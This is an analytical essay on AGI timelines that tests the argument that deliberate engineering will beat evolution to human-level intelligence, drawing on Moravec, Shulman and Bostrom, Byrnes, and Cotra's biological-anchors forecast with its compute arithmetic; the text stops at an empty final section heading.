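# Will deliberate engineering bring artificial general intelligence within years rather than decades?

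## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. For most of the history of computing it was a remote hope. It is now a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on what might follow human-level AI. People disagree widely about how soon those organisations will succeed, and one popular argument that they will succeed soon starts from biology.

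Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from simple nervous systems to human brains. Mutations happened at random, and it took at least a generation to show whether each one was useful. Engineers, by contrast, know what they are trying to build. They can test and drop an idea within a week, copy a better one from a competitor and buy more computers. Many people therefore conclude that engineers should need only a few years to do what took evolution so long.

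Industry leaders do predict AGI within years. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, down from the five to ten he gave in December 2025. Part of his confidence comes from the progress of AI agents, programs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. None of the reasons Tom's Guide reports involve evolution. A person can expect AGI within years without relying on the biological argument, and can also accept much of that argument without expecting AGI so soon.

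### Four claims in one

The popular version runs together four claims that need different evidence:

- Human-level AI is possible. The main evidence is that brains exist and are physical objects, plus whatever reasons there are to think that computers can or cannot do what brains do.
- Deliberate design gets there faster than natural selection did. Here the evidence is a comparison of speeds, ideally on problems that both evolution and engineers have solved.
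- Design is fast enough to finish within ten years. This needs an estimate of how much work remains, and measurements of the present pace.
- The line of work that AI companies now pursue is the one that will finish. The evidence is about today's systems: what they can do, what they lack, and whether more of the same will supply it.

The ten-year claim implies that human-level AI is possible and that design is faster than evolution, but someone could accept both of those and still reject the ten-year claim. Suppose evolution needed 500 million years. Engineers working a million times faster would need 500 years, those working ten million times faster would need 50, and those working fifty million times faster would need ten. Engineers are faster than evolution in all three cases, so that fact alone doesn't establish how long they will take.

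The claim that today's line of work will lead to AGI is somewhat separate from the claim about when AGI will arrive. Some other design, perhaps one nobody has tried yet, could produce AGI by 2035 while the current approach stalls, or the current approach could get there in 2060. The distinction matters because nearly all the measurements of AI progress come from systems of the current kind, and a reader who thinks those systems will not lead to AGI should give the measurements much less weight.

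### What engineers design and what training finds

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the architecture, usually a transformer, which determines how the network combines the pieces of its input. They also choose the training objective, which is the score that training increases. For a language model, this is at first how accurately it predicts the next fragment of text, and later often how well it does tasks that a program can check, such as writing software that passes tests. Engineers also choose the data and the tools the finished system can use, such as a search engine or a place to run code.

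A network's weights start as random numbers and are then adjusted by a training program, not written by a person. The program passes a batch of text through the network, measures how far off the predictions were, and works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes all those changes at once, then repeats the process with new batches an enormous number of times. If the network learns to do algebra, that ability is somewhere in the weights, and the engineers find out about it by testing.

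This makes the contrast between blind evolution and directed design less clear. People choose the architecture, objective, data and tools, but they don't plan what the weights should be. Training searches for the weights, and this search is much better informed than natural selection because every step has a calculated direction. Genewein and colleagues make a related point about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. They argue that AIXI should be compared with an architecture together with its training method, since a finished model is only what such a method produces. Comparisons with biology need the same care, because it isn't obvious whether a training run corresponds to the evolution of a brain or to a childhood, and the answer changes the calculations a great deal.

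### Compute, scaling and efficiency

One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. People in the field also use "compute" to mean computing resources in general.

Scaling means improving a system by using more compute, data or parameters (roughly, weights) while keeping much the same design. A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach the same level of performance. Forecasters multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If a company uses four times as much training compute as a year earlier, and its methods now need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown eightfold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is actually growing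 roughly tenfold a year, counting cheaper hardware, larger spending and better algorithms, and they call that estimate conservative.

Effective compute has two limitations. First, "the same result" has to mean the same result on some measure of ability, and different measures give different efficiency gains. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), whose forecasting model relies on effective compute, acknowledge this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and add that the idea of one training-compute number that determines capability looks increasingly fraught. Second, effective compute is an input, and Genewein and colleagues allow that exponential growth in it might produce exponential growth in ability, only linear growth, or something in between.

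The split between scaling and efficiency also matters for the evolutionary argument, which is appealing because designers are clever. If most of the progress came from larger computers, its pace would depend on money, chips and electricity at least as much as on the designers' foresight.

### What forecasters mean by arrival

"AGI" has so many meanings that the forecasting group AI Futures Project has more or less abandoned the word for precise purposes. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a series of milestones in its place. Academic surveys have their own targets, which go back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and reappear, with some changes, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). From narrow to broad, the main ones are these:

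| Target | What the AI must be able to do | Wording from |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of an AGI project | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research and development, with a judgement of which experiments to run that matches the top human researcher's | AI Futures Project |
| AI that does all desk work ("top-human-expert-dominating AI", TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
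| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* |
| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |

The milestones at the narrow end have fairly concrete tests. Under the August 2026 definition by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, an automated coder exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The AI Futures Project counts a system as TED-AI if, placed in the present day with three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The system need not do all of those jobs at the same time.

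The survey targets are looser. "Every task" in HLMI includes physical work, so an AI that outperformed every lawyer and mathematician would still fall short without capable robot hands. The definition of HLMI also varies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave one group of respondents a version that requires AI to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is much easier than performing every task.

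The definitions of HLMI and full automation of labour look almost equivalent, yet the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* produced median dates about 70 years apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, say that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. This misreads the question, which included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The gap probably reflects how people react to the words "tasks" and "occupations" more than any view about AI, which is a reason to be wary of both dates.

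Sarma and colleagues' distinction between when a capability exists and when it affects the economy is still useful. A capability can exist inside one company, then spread into ordinary products, and only later affect productivity or employment. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

### The 2036 test

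From here on, "within years" means that AGI exists by the end of 2036, and the question is how probable that is. "Decades" means 20 years or more, so that AGI arrives after the end of 2046. An arrival between those dates counts as undecided, since a reasonable person could describe 2041 either way. The claim also fails if AGI never arrives.

As at the start, AGI means a system that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, and one such system in one laboratory is enough. The test does not include sales, robots or effects on employment, and it sets no limit on running costs. This standard is close to the one Genewein and colleagues use, which is the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It is easier to meet than TED-AI, and far easier than what Hassabis seems to mean. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system trained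 only on knowledge from before 1912 would have to derive general relativity by itself, as very few humans could.

TED-AI is harder to achieve than AGI, so a forecast that gives TED-AI a 30% chance by 2036 implies at least a 30% chance of AGI by then. A forecast for the automated coder implies no such minimum, because software is only one part of cognitive work.

"Most" is still vague, and people will disagree about borderline systems, but a vague bar is better than none. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of forecasts for the coming year with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Benaich grades his own forecasts each year, which few people do, but Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that nobody will be able to mark this one right or wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with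 Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes a better approach to a loose company prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. It spells out what would count as success before giving odds of about 6%.

### How to read a forecast date

Most forecasts give a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Half the probability falls after that date and may be spread over a long period. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for full automation of coding. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027, five years before the median, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085, more than fifty years after the median.

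A median also differs from the date in a scenario. Many readers of *AI 2027*, a story of rapid AI progress that Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, thought its writers expected the events to happen in 2027. Kokotajlo later wrote that their timelines were longer than that even at publication, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

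Many published dates are conditional, meaning that they hold only if something else is true. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a good example. The institute asked its panel when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, on a demanding definition: better than the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. It is easy to quote the answer as "experts say 2050". But half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. The experts also gave a 25% conditional chance by 2039, which comes to about 20% overall, and a 75% conditional chance by 2065, or about 60% overall. The date at which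 the overall chance passes one half therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying the medians of two separate questions is only approximate, but the direction of the correction is certain.)

The most important condition for the 2036 test is that nobody slows down. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown by governments or the AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now state all their dates on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They admit that they were unclear about this before, because their published notes implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns while some of them were assuming none. In the same month, AI Futures Project published proposals for regulation to pace AI development in the United States. If anything like them became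 law, the full-speed dates would no longer apply.

A forecast about the actual world must combine the full-speed forecast with the chance of a slowdown and the chance of AGI despite one. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI by 2036 has a 60% chance at full speed and a 20% chance under a long slowdown, and that the chance of a long slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. The possibility of a slowdown moves the forecast from above even odds to below, with the same assumptions about the technology. The 2036 test concerns the actual world, so delays that people choose count against the claim just as unavoidable engineering delays do.

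## Comparing the speed of evolution with the speed of engineering

The biological argument for AGI dates back to at least 1976, when Hans Moravec, then a Stanford graduate student, wrote *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, an essay complaining that AI researchers had far too little computing power. He pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once, in octopuses, in crows and ravens, and in mammals, and concluded that people should be able to build it "in short order". Birds, bats and insects had likewise shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

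Moravec also thought that technology moves faster than biology because people exchange ideas on a huge scale and can predict how simple things will turn out before trying them. Better communication, more wealth and a larger population also allow more experiments. But he thought that inventors and natural selection work in essentially the same way, by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes from different lines. He estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than brains and that electronics could close the gap in a decade. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected human-class computing power to be cheap within a few decades, according to a summary by ^z (2023), in *MindChildren*.

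The philosopher David Chalmers made a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Evolution produced human-level intelligence without forethought, he wrote, so people, who have forethought, should be able to produce it much faster and probably will "before long", by which he meant within centuries. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He was cautious because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, which is a judgement about the AI of 2010 rather than about evolution. Chalmers thus defended the argument without expecting AGI by 2036.

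### The premises, step by step

The fullest analysis of the argument is by Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*. Lightly reworded, their main version runs:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If so, it is "non-hard" for evolution to produce it, meaning roughly that a planet like Earth does not need extraordinary luck.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
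4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
5. Engineers will therefore build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom treat step 1 as well established and are willing to grant step 4. Step 3 introduces engineers, and facts about evolution don't support it on their own. To accept it, a person must already believe, on other evidence, that AI researchers are good at solving problems of this kind. As Shulman and Bostrom note, someone with enough faith in researchers doesn't need the argument from evolution, because they would expect success even on problems that evolution found extremely hard. The argument can therefore persuade only people who are moderately optimistic about engineers and unsure how hard the problem is.

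A second version of the argument relies less on engineers' ingenuity. They would write a genetic algorithm, a program that mutates candidate designs, tests them and breeds from the best, and run it on a computer fast enough to repeat what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take if the program were as inefficient as natural selection, and found it out of reach even after another century of Moore's law (the long-running growth in computing power for a given price). This version therefore works only if engineers can run a far more efficient search than natural selection, so it too depends on how much better they are than evolution.

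### Evolution's handicaps and advantages

Natural selection doesn't favour a change that would help only after further changes, so a population can get stuck with a design that is better than any similar one but much worse than some very different design. An engineer who notices this can start again. Useful biological inventions also tend to stay within the lineage that evolved them. The octopus eye has no blind spot, because its optic nerve connects at the back of the retina, but vertebrates, whose eyes evolved separately, have never been able to copy it. AI companies, by contrast, routinely copy each other's methods.

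Each generation also takes a long time. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor roughly 6 million years ago, which is only 240,000 generations at 25 years each. The actual number is somewhat higher, because apes breed younger.

Natural selection favors reproduction, not intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before its ability to learn has helped it. Much of the selection has nothing to do with thinking. Immune systems and parasites, for example, have been adapting to each other for a very long time.

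These handicaps are real, but nobody knows how much computation they waste, and the comparison depends on that amount. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone can tell, avoiding the waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Five orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred thousand, and 25 is a factor of ten trillion trillion.

Evolution also has advantages that the popular argument leaves out. It runs an immense number of trials at once. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, each a test of a slightly different design. Evolution also tests its designs in a physical world that is already rich, consistent and full of other animals that are themselves adapting. Engineers need computing power for every world they simulate, and a realistic one takes far more than a simple one. They could evolve robots in the real world instead, but only in real time, and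 Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this might take millions of years to repeat the important developments. They think a well-chosen artificial environment would work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but engineers would still have to find such an environment.

Engineering and evolution both find designs faster by building in modules. Moravec observed that the effort of finding the best design grows exponentially with the number of parts if all the parts have to be right together. Suppose a device has 12 parts, with 10 options for each. Testing every combination takes 10¹², or a trillion, trials. Perfecting four modules of three parts each takes 10³ trials per module, or 4,000 in total, plus whatever it takes to join them. The result may be less efficient than the best possible design, but it arrives much sooner. Evolution built this way from proteins to cells to organs to animals,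 so natural selection finds designs faster than the phrase "random mutation" suggests.

Much of Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* is about how technology differs from evolution, though its epigraph is the biologist Leslie Orgel's "second rule", that evolution is cleverer than you are. Engineers have some understanding of what they are changing, so they can make large leaps where natural selection mostly makes small steps. They also borrow freely from other designs. Boudry and Friederich ask whether AI will evolve selfish drives, and they do not estimate how much faster these advantages make engineering. No one else in this literature has estimated that for intelligence as a whole.

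### What flight does and doesn't prove

An October 1903 *New York Times* editorial, quoted in the Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, used the evolution of birds to estimate when people would fly. Its writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become an easy flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics, working together continuously, might produce a flying machine in one to ten million years. These estimates imply that engineering is a thousand times slower than evolution. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later, on 17 December.

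The mistake is a fair warning against assuming that a slow biological process implies a slow technological one. But the 69 days reflect only the editor's unlucky timing. The Wrights had taken up the problem seriously after Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, died in 1896, and the English engineer George Cayley had sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799. The engineering therefore took about seven years or about a century, depending on which date one counts from.

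Daniel Kokotajlo drew a more careful lesson in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). People often say that AGI must be far off because the brain is so complex, poorly understood and efficient. Kokotajlo replied that all of this was true of birds as well. The first aeroplanes were crude and wasteful by comparison, but their builders could succeed without understanding feathers once they had enough of a few key ingredients, above all engine power for a given weight, and had gone through some trial and error. Complexity in the natural version is therefore weak evidence that the artificial one will be difficult to build. That seems right to me as a reply to the pessimists, but it only removes a reason to expect a long wait and doesn't give a reason to expect a short one. The argument also helps only if people can tell what the key ingredients are.

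Moravec thought power was the key to flight, and wrote that with enough of it anything will fly. In a 1901 lecture quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright said that engineers could already build engines light and strong enough, and that the one serious problem left was how to balance and steer. AI researchers had the same dispute in the 1970s. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough but researchers lacked theory, and joked that they needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" worth of it. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a set of notes in McCarthy's files, expresses doubt that even a billion times more processing power would guarantee human-level intelligence with the ideas of the day, but allows that the shortest path might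 well include Moravec's millionfold increase. The history of flight can't settle whether AI needs power or theory more, since aeroplanes needed both light engines and a method of control.

Flight is also a single case, and people cite it because it worked. A fair test would start with a list of things that organisms do and engineers have tried to copy, drawn up without regard to the results. Self-reproduction would be on that list. A bacterium takes in simple chemicals and builds a complete working copy of itself, often in under an hour. John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the late 1940s, and engineers still have no machine that can live in the wild, gather its own raw materials and make another of its kind. Shulman and Bostrom mention the difficulty of building such robots in passing. (Companies have had little reason to try, since factories do the job, so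 this case isn't clean evidence either.)

Engineers overtook biology at chess within about forty years, as programs went from beginner level in 1956 to beating the world champion in 1997. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes this progress to a handful of good ideas, stored knowledge of openings and endings, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. But Shulman and Bostrom note that chess algorithms don't easily adapt to other mental work, so this success is little evidence of how long general intelligence would take.

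### Working the arithmetic

The earlier example used a round figure of 500 million years for evolution. The middle row of this table uses the age of nervous systems, about 600 million years, and the other rows count from different starting points.

| Evolution's time, counted from | Design 1 million times faster | 10 million times faster | 100 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The split from chimpanzees (6 million years) | 6 years | 7 months | 3 weeks |
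| The first nervous systems (600 million years) | 600 years | 60 years | 6 years |
| The beginnings of life (4 billion years) | 4,000 years | 400 years | 40 years |

The top row makes sense only if engineers already have something equivalent to an ape. The bottom row includes the time cells took to evolve, which engineers can skip because computers run on electricity. The notes in McCarthy's files make a similar point, that evolution apparently spent most of its time on very simple organisms. The middle row is the most reasonable, but its estimates still range from 6 to 600 years. By that row, engineers would have to be 60 million times faster than evolution to finish within ten years of starting.

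In 1998 Moravec estimated that the information-handling capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had grown during human evolution. Dividing 600 million years by that ratio gives 60 years, but the ratio covers only hardware and doesn't measure how quickly people work out what to do with it.

The gap Moravec described between computers and the brain did not close on schedule. In 1976 he estimated that computers fell short by a factor of a million. In 1998 he rated the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and a recent personal computer at a little over 100 MIPS, again a factor of about a million. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's power about a hundredfold, and researchers had moved from very expensive machines to cheap ones.

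The calculation also needs a starting date. AI research is usually said to have begun with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and sixty years from then ended in 2016. If all 600 million years count and the 70 years up to 2026 were not enough to produce artificial general intelligence, engineers have on average been less than about 8.6 million times faster than evolution. This sets an upper limit but no lower one. The average is also a poor guide to the present because, by Moravec's account, for about thirty of those years the typical AI program ran on a computer with roughly the power of an insect's brain.

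The comparison alone therefore can't establish when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Concluding "within years" requires a separate assumption about how much faster engineering is than evolution, and the evidence for that assumption would have to be about AI research.

### Evolution may have been lucky

Step 2 of the argument is that evolving intelligence was not extraordinarily hard. This doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities, that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life and that it evolves on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, since otherwise nobody would be there to look. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

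The figure of 600 million years comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If life on nearly all similar planets never gets beyond worms, the typical time is much longer, and the figures in the table are too low by an unknown factor.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under one principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. Far more such observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so someone who accepts the principle can be almost certain that evolving intelligence is not absurdly hard, whatever the fossils show. Many people find that too good to be true. The principle also implies that anyone who gives some initial probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does.

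Under the main alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers in some class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. On this view, we can learn little from the existence of human intelligence, but we can learn a lot from the existence of things humans did *not* need. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation. Suppose it occurs either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Finding echolocating bats on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, because people would have been here to look either way.

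Intelligence also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large brains, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also make tools. Humans could have existed without any of these animals, so their abilities are evidence that getting from a worm's nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not a freak event.

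Shulman gives three readings of this in his slides. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from that worm. Or the last stretch, from crow or chimpanzee to human, may be very hard. Or evolution may have been lucky to produce the worm's nervous system, which was unusually easy to extend and so benefited all its descendants. That only one species reached the human level is weak evidence for the second reading. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to reach it may stop others from following, as humans may have done by driving other hominids extinct, so people could expect to be the only species at that level even if the last stretch were easy.

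Timing helps somewhat with the second reading. Robin Hanson, an economist, imagines a person who must pick several locks by trial and error within an hour. Most people who face very hard locks fail, and we hear only from those who succeed. Among the successes, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, even if some are much harder than others, and the time left at the end is about as long as one hard lock takes. A lot of time left over therefore suggests that there were few hard locks.

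Earth has existed for about 4.5 billion years and can perhaps support life for another 1.1 billion. The chance of completing *n* hard steps, each unlikely in the time available, within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that complete all the steps, the share that do so as early as Earth did is therefore about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ, which is roughly a fifth for seven steps and one in 700 for thirty. This makes a long series of hard steps unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

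The evidence counts against many of the ways in which evolving intelligence could have been hard, especially after nervous systems appeared, which is the part engineers have most reason to care about. A single remaining difficulty may still be enough to cause trouble. Step 2 is weakened but usable, and step 3 is still the larger weakness.

### Which part of AI research corresponds to evolution?

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, rejects the premise that AGI will be developed the way evolution developed the brain. Byrnes separates an outer algorithm, which searches for designs, from the inner algorithm it finds. In biology, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is whatever the brain does, including how it learns during a lifetime. If AGI development followed this pattern, engineers would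 automate the outer search and let it discover the inner algorithm. Byrnes instead expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, perhaps with an automated search for a few settings, as they have usually done in machine learning. One reason he gives is that an outer search takes a lot of computation, because it must run the inner learning process again for every candidate, and a brain-like process may need a long time to learn anything worth testing.

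On this view, the genome corresponds to the code that researchers write, and a training run corresponds to a lifetime of learning. The genome's 3 billion letters hold less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so learning must supply much of the rest. Engineers therefore need to find a good learning algorithm rather than repeat 600 million years of selection. That algorithm could be quite unlike the brain's, since, according to the notes on Moravec's essay, "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

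If Byrnes is right, estimates of the work evolution did are a poor guide to the work that remains. The wait could be much shorter, or it could be long if the missing algorithm is hard to think of. His objection would defeat the argument based on genetic algorithms but not the simpler point that intelligence is physically possible.

Large language models don't fit neatly on either side, however. A trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, using a procedure that nobody wrote and that training produced. At least part of what Byrnes calls the inner algorithm was therefore found by search.

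This weakens the claim that engineers will be fast because they know what they are building. They also share one of evolution's handicaps. Natural selection rewards offspring and produced intelligence as a by-product, and the first stage of training a language model also rewards something other than intelligence, which is predicting text. Small experiments are quick, but the largest training runs take weeks or months and cost a great deal, so engineers' trial and error is slower where it matters most.

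On the other hand, engineers can partly copy what evolution has already produced, because a language model learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, the product of evolved brains and thousands of years of culture. This makes training much faster than anything in natural history, at least for abilities that people have written down, and is another reason why a ratio taken from natural history would not apply to it.

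## Turning biology into an estimate of the computing power needed

Nobody knows how much more engineers get done in a year than evolution does, so years are a poor unit for comparing the two. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared amounts of computation instead. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she used facts about brains and evolution to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, then estimated when somebody could afford that many. Her median date was about 2050. The draft, usually called Bio Anchors, became one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s.

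"TAI" stands for transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's draft, she asked about a single trained model whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is close to AGI but not the same, since a model that could do scientific research but not most other cognitive work might qualify.

### From one lifetime to all of evolution

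Cotra's smallest estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and peak productivity. She took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central figure for the brain and a billion seconds, about 32 years, for the period. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019, according to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*.

Cotra doubted that 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience, yet neither was close to transformative. Babies may also be born with some knowledge that a network has to learn, such as what faces look like. She raised the median "somewhat arbitrarily" by a factor of 1,000, to 10²⁷. She then reasoned that if training runs only a little larger than AlphaStar's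 were enough, some company would already have paid for one, so she removed most of the probability from that range. This moved the median to 10²⁸.

Her three neural-network anchors take only the size of the model from biology. She assumed a network that does 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. That is ten times her figure for the brain. By the proportions of existing networks, such a model would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training cost is then

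training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

*F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. The model needs *K* × *P*ᵅ trials, with *K* and α estimated from existing systems. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many trials.

*H*, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A program can check a guess at the next word immediately, but the results of a business decision may take a year to appear. Cotra called *H* her largest uncertainty and split it into short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (up to 12 days) and long (up to 32 years) ranges.

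The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but replaces the parameter count with the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA. Cotra was sceptical of it because no existing network did so much computation with so few parameters. She also noted that nobody had built a mouse-sized model that could learn new video games as quickly as people do, though it should have cost only about $2.25 million if the anchor were right.

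For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first nervous systems by the computation all animals typically performed per second. Most ancestors were tiny, so she treated the average one as a nematode, a worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and assumed 10²¹ of them were alive at a time. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second and a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Even today, seven billion human brains together perform slightly less computation per second than those worms.

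| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

The weights are judgements. Cotra defended the 90% for "evolution's total or less" by noting that natural selection is much less efficient than training on narrow tasks. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than she attributed to one second of evolution. If training were only as efficient as evolution, that much computation should have produced nothing cleverer than the first jellyfish-like animals.

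### From FLOP to a date

For the second half of the method, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, and that better methods would halve the FLOP needed every two to three years, within limits that differed by anchor. The combined result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, as Epoch AI reports. The median was 2052. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

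Some of these inputs proved fairly accurate. Cotra's assumptions for 2025 imply a largest run of about 4×10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model, as of September 2025, was about 5×10²⁶. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traces most of the forecast's error to algorithmic efficiency. Cotra expected it to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved about threefold a year.

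Cotra's main evidence for how quickly algorithms become more efficient was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to allow for harder problems. Alexander argues that she should have shortened it, because later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already made the obvious gains. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Early forecasts by superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) also differed substantially from hers on hardware costs, spending and efficiency, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

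In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI's contribution to AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, and the model then gave 2030. Epoch AI's figures have effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. Alexander remarks that 2030 matches current opinion, but the match isn't independent support for that opinion because Davidson's model assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling up methods like today's.

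Models of this type now have central estimates in the 2030s, and Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test them as rigorously as climate or macroeconomic models. Largely because of one input, Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now treat as central, which shows why such testing is needed.

### How far away is the evolution anchor?

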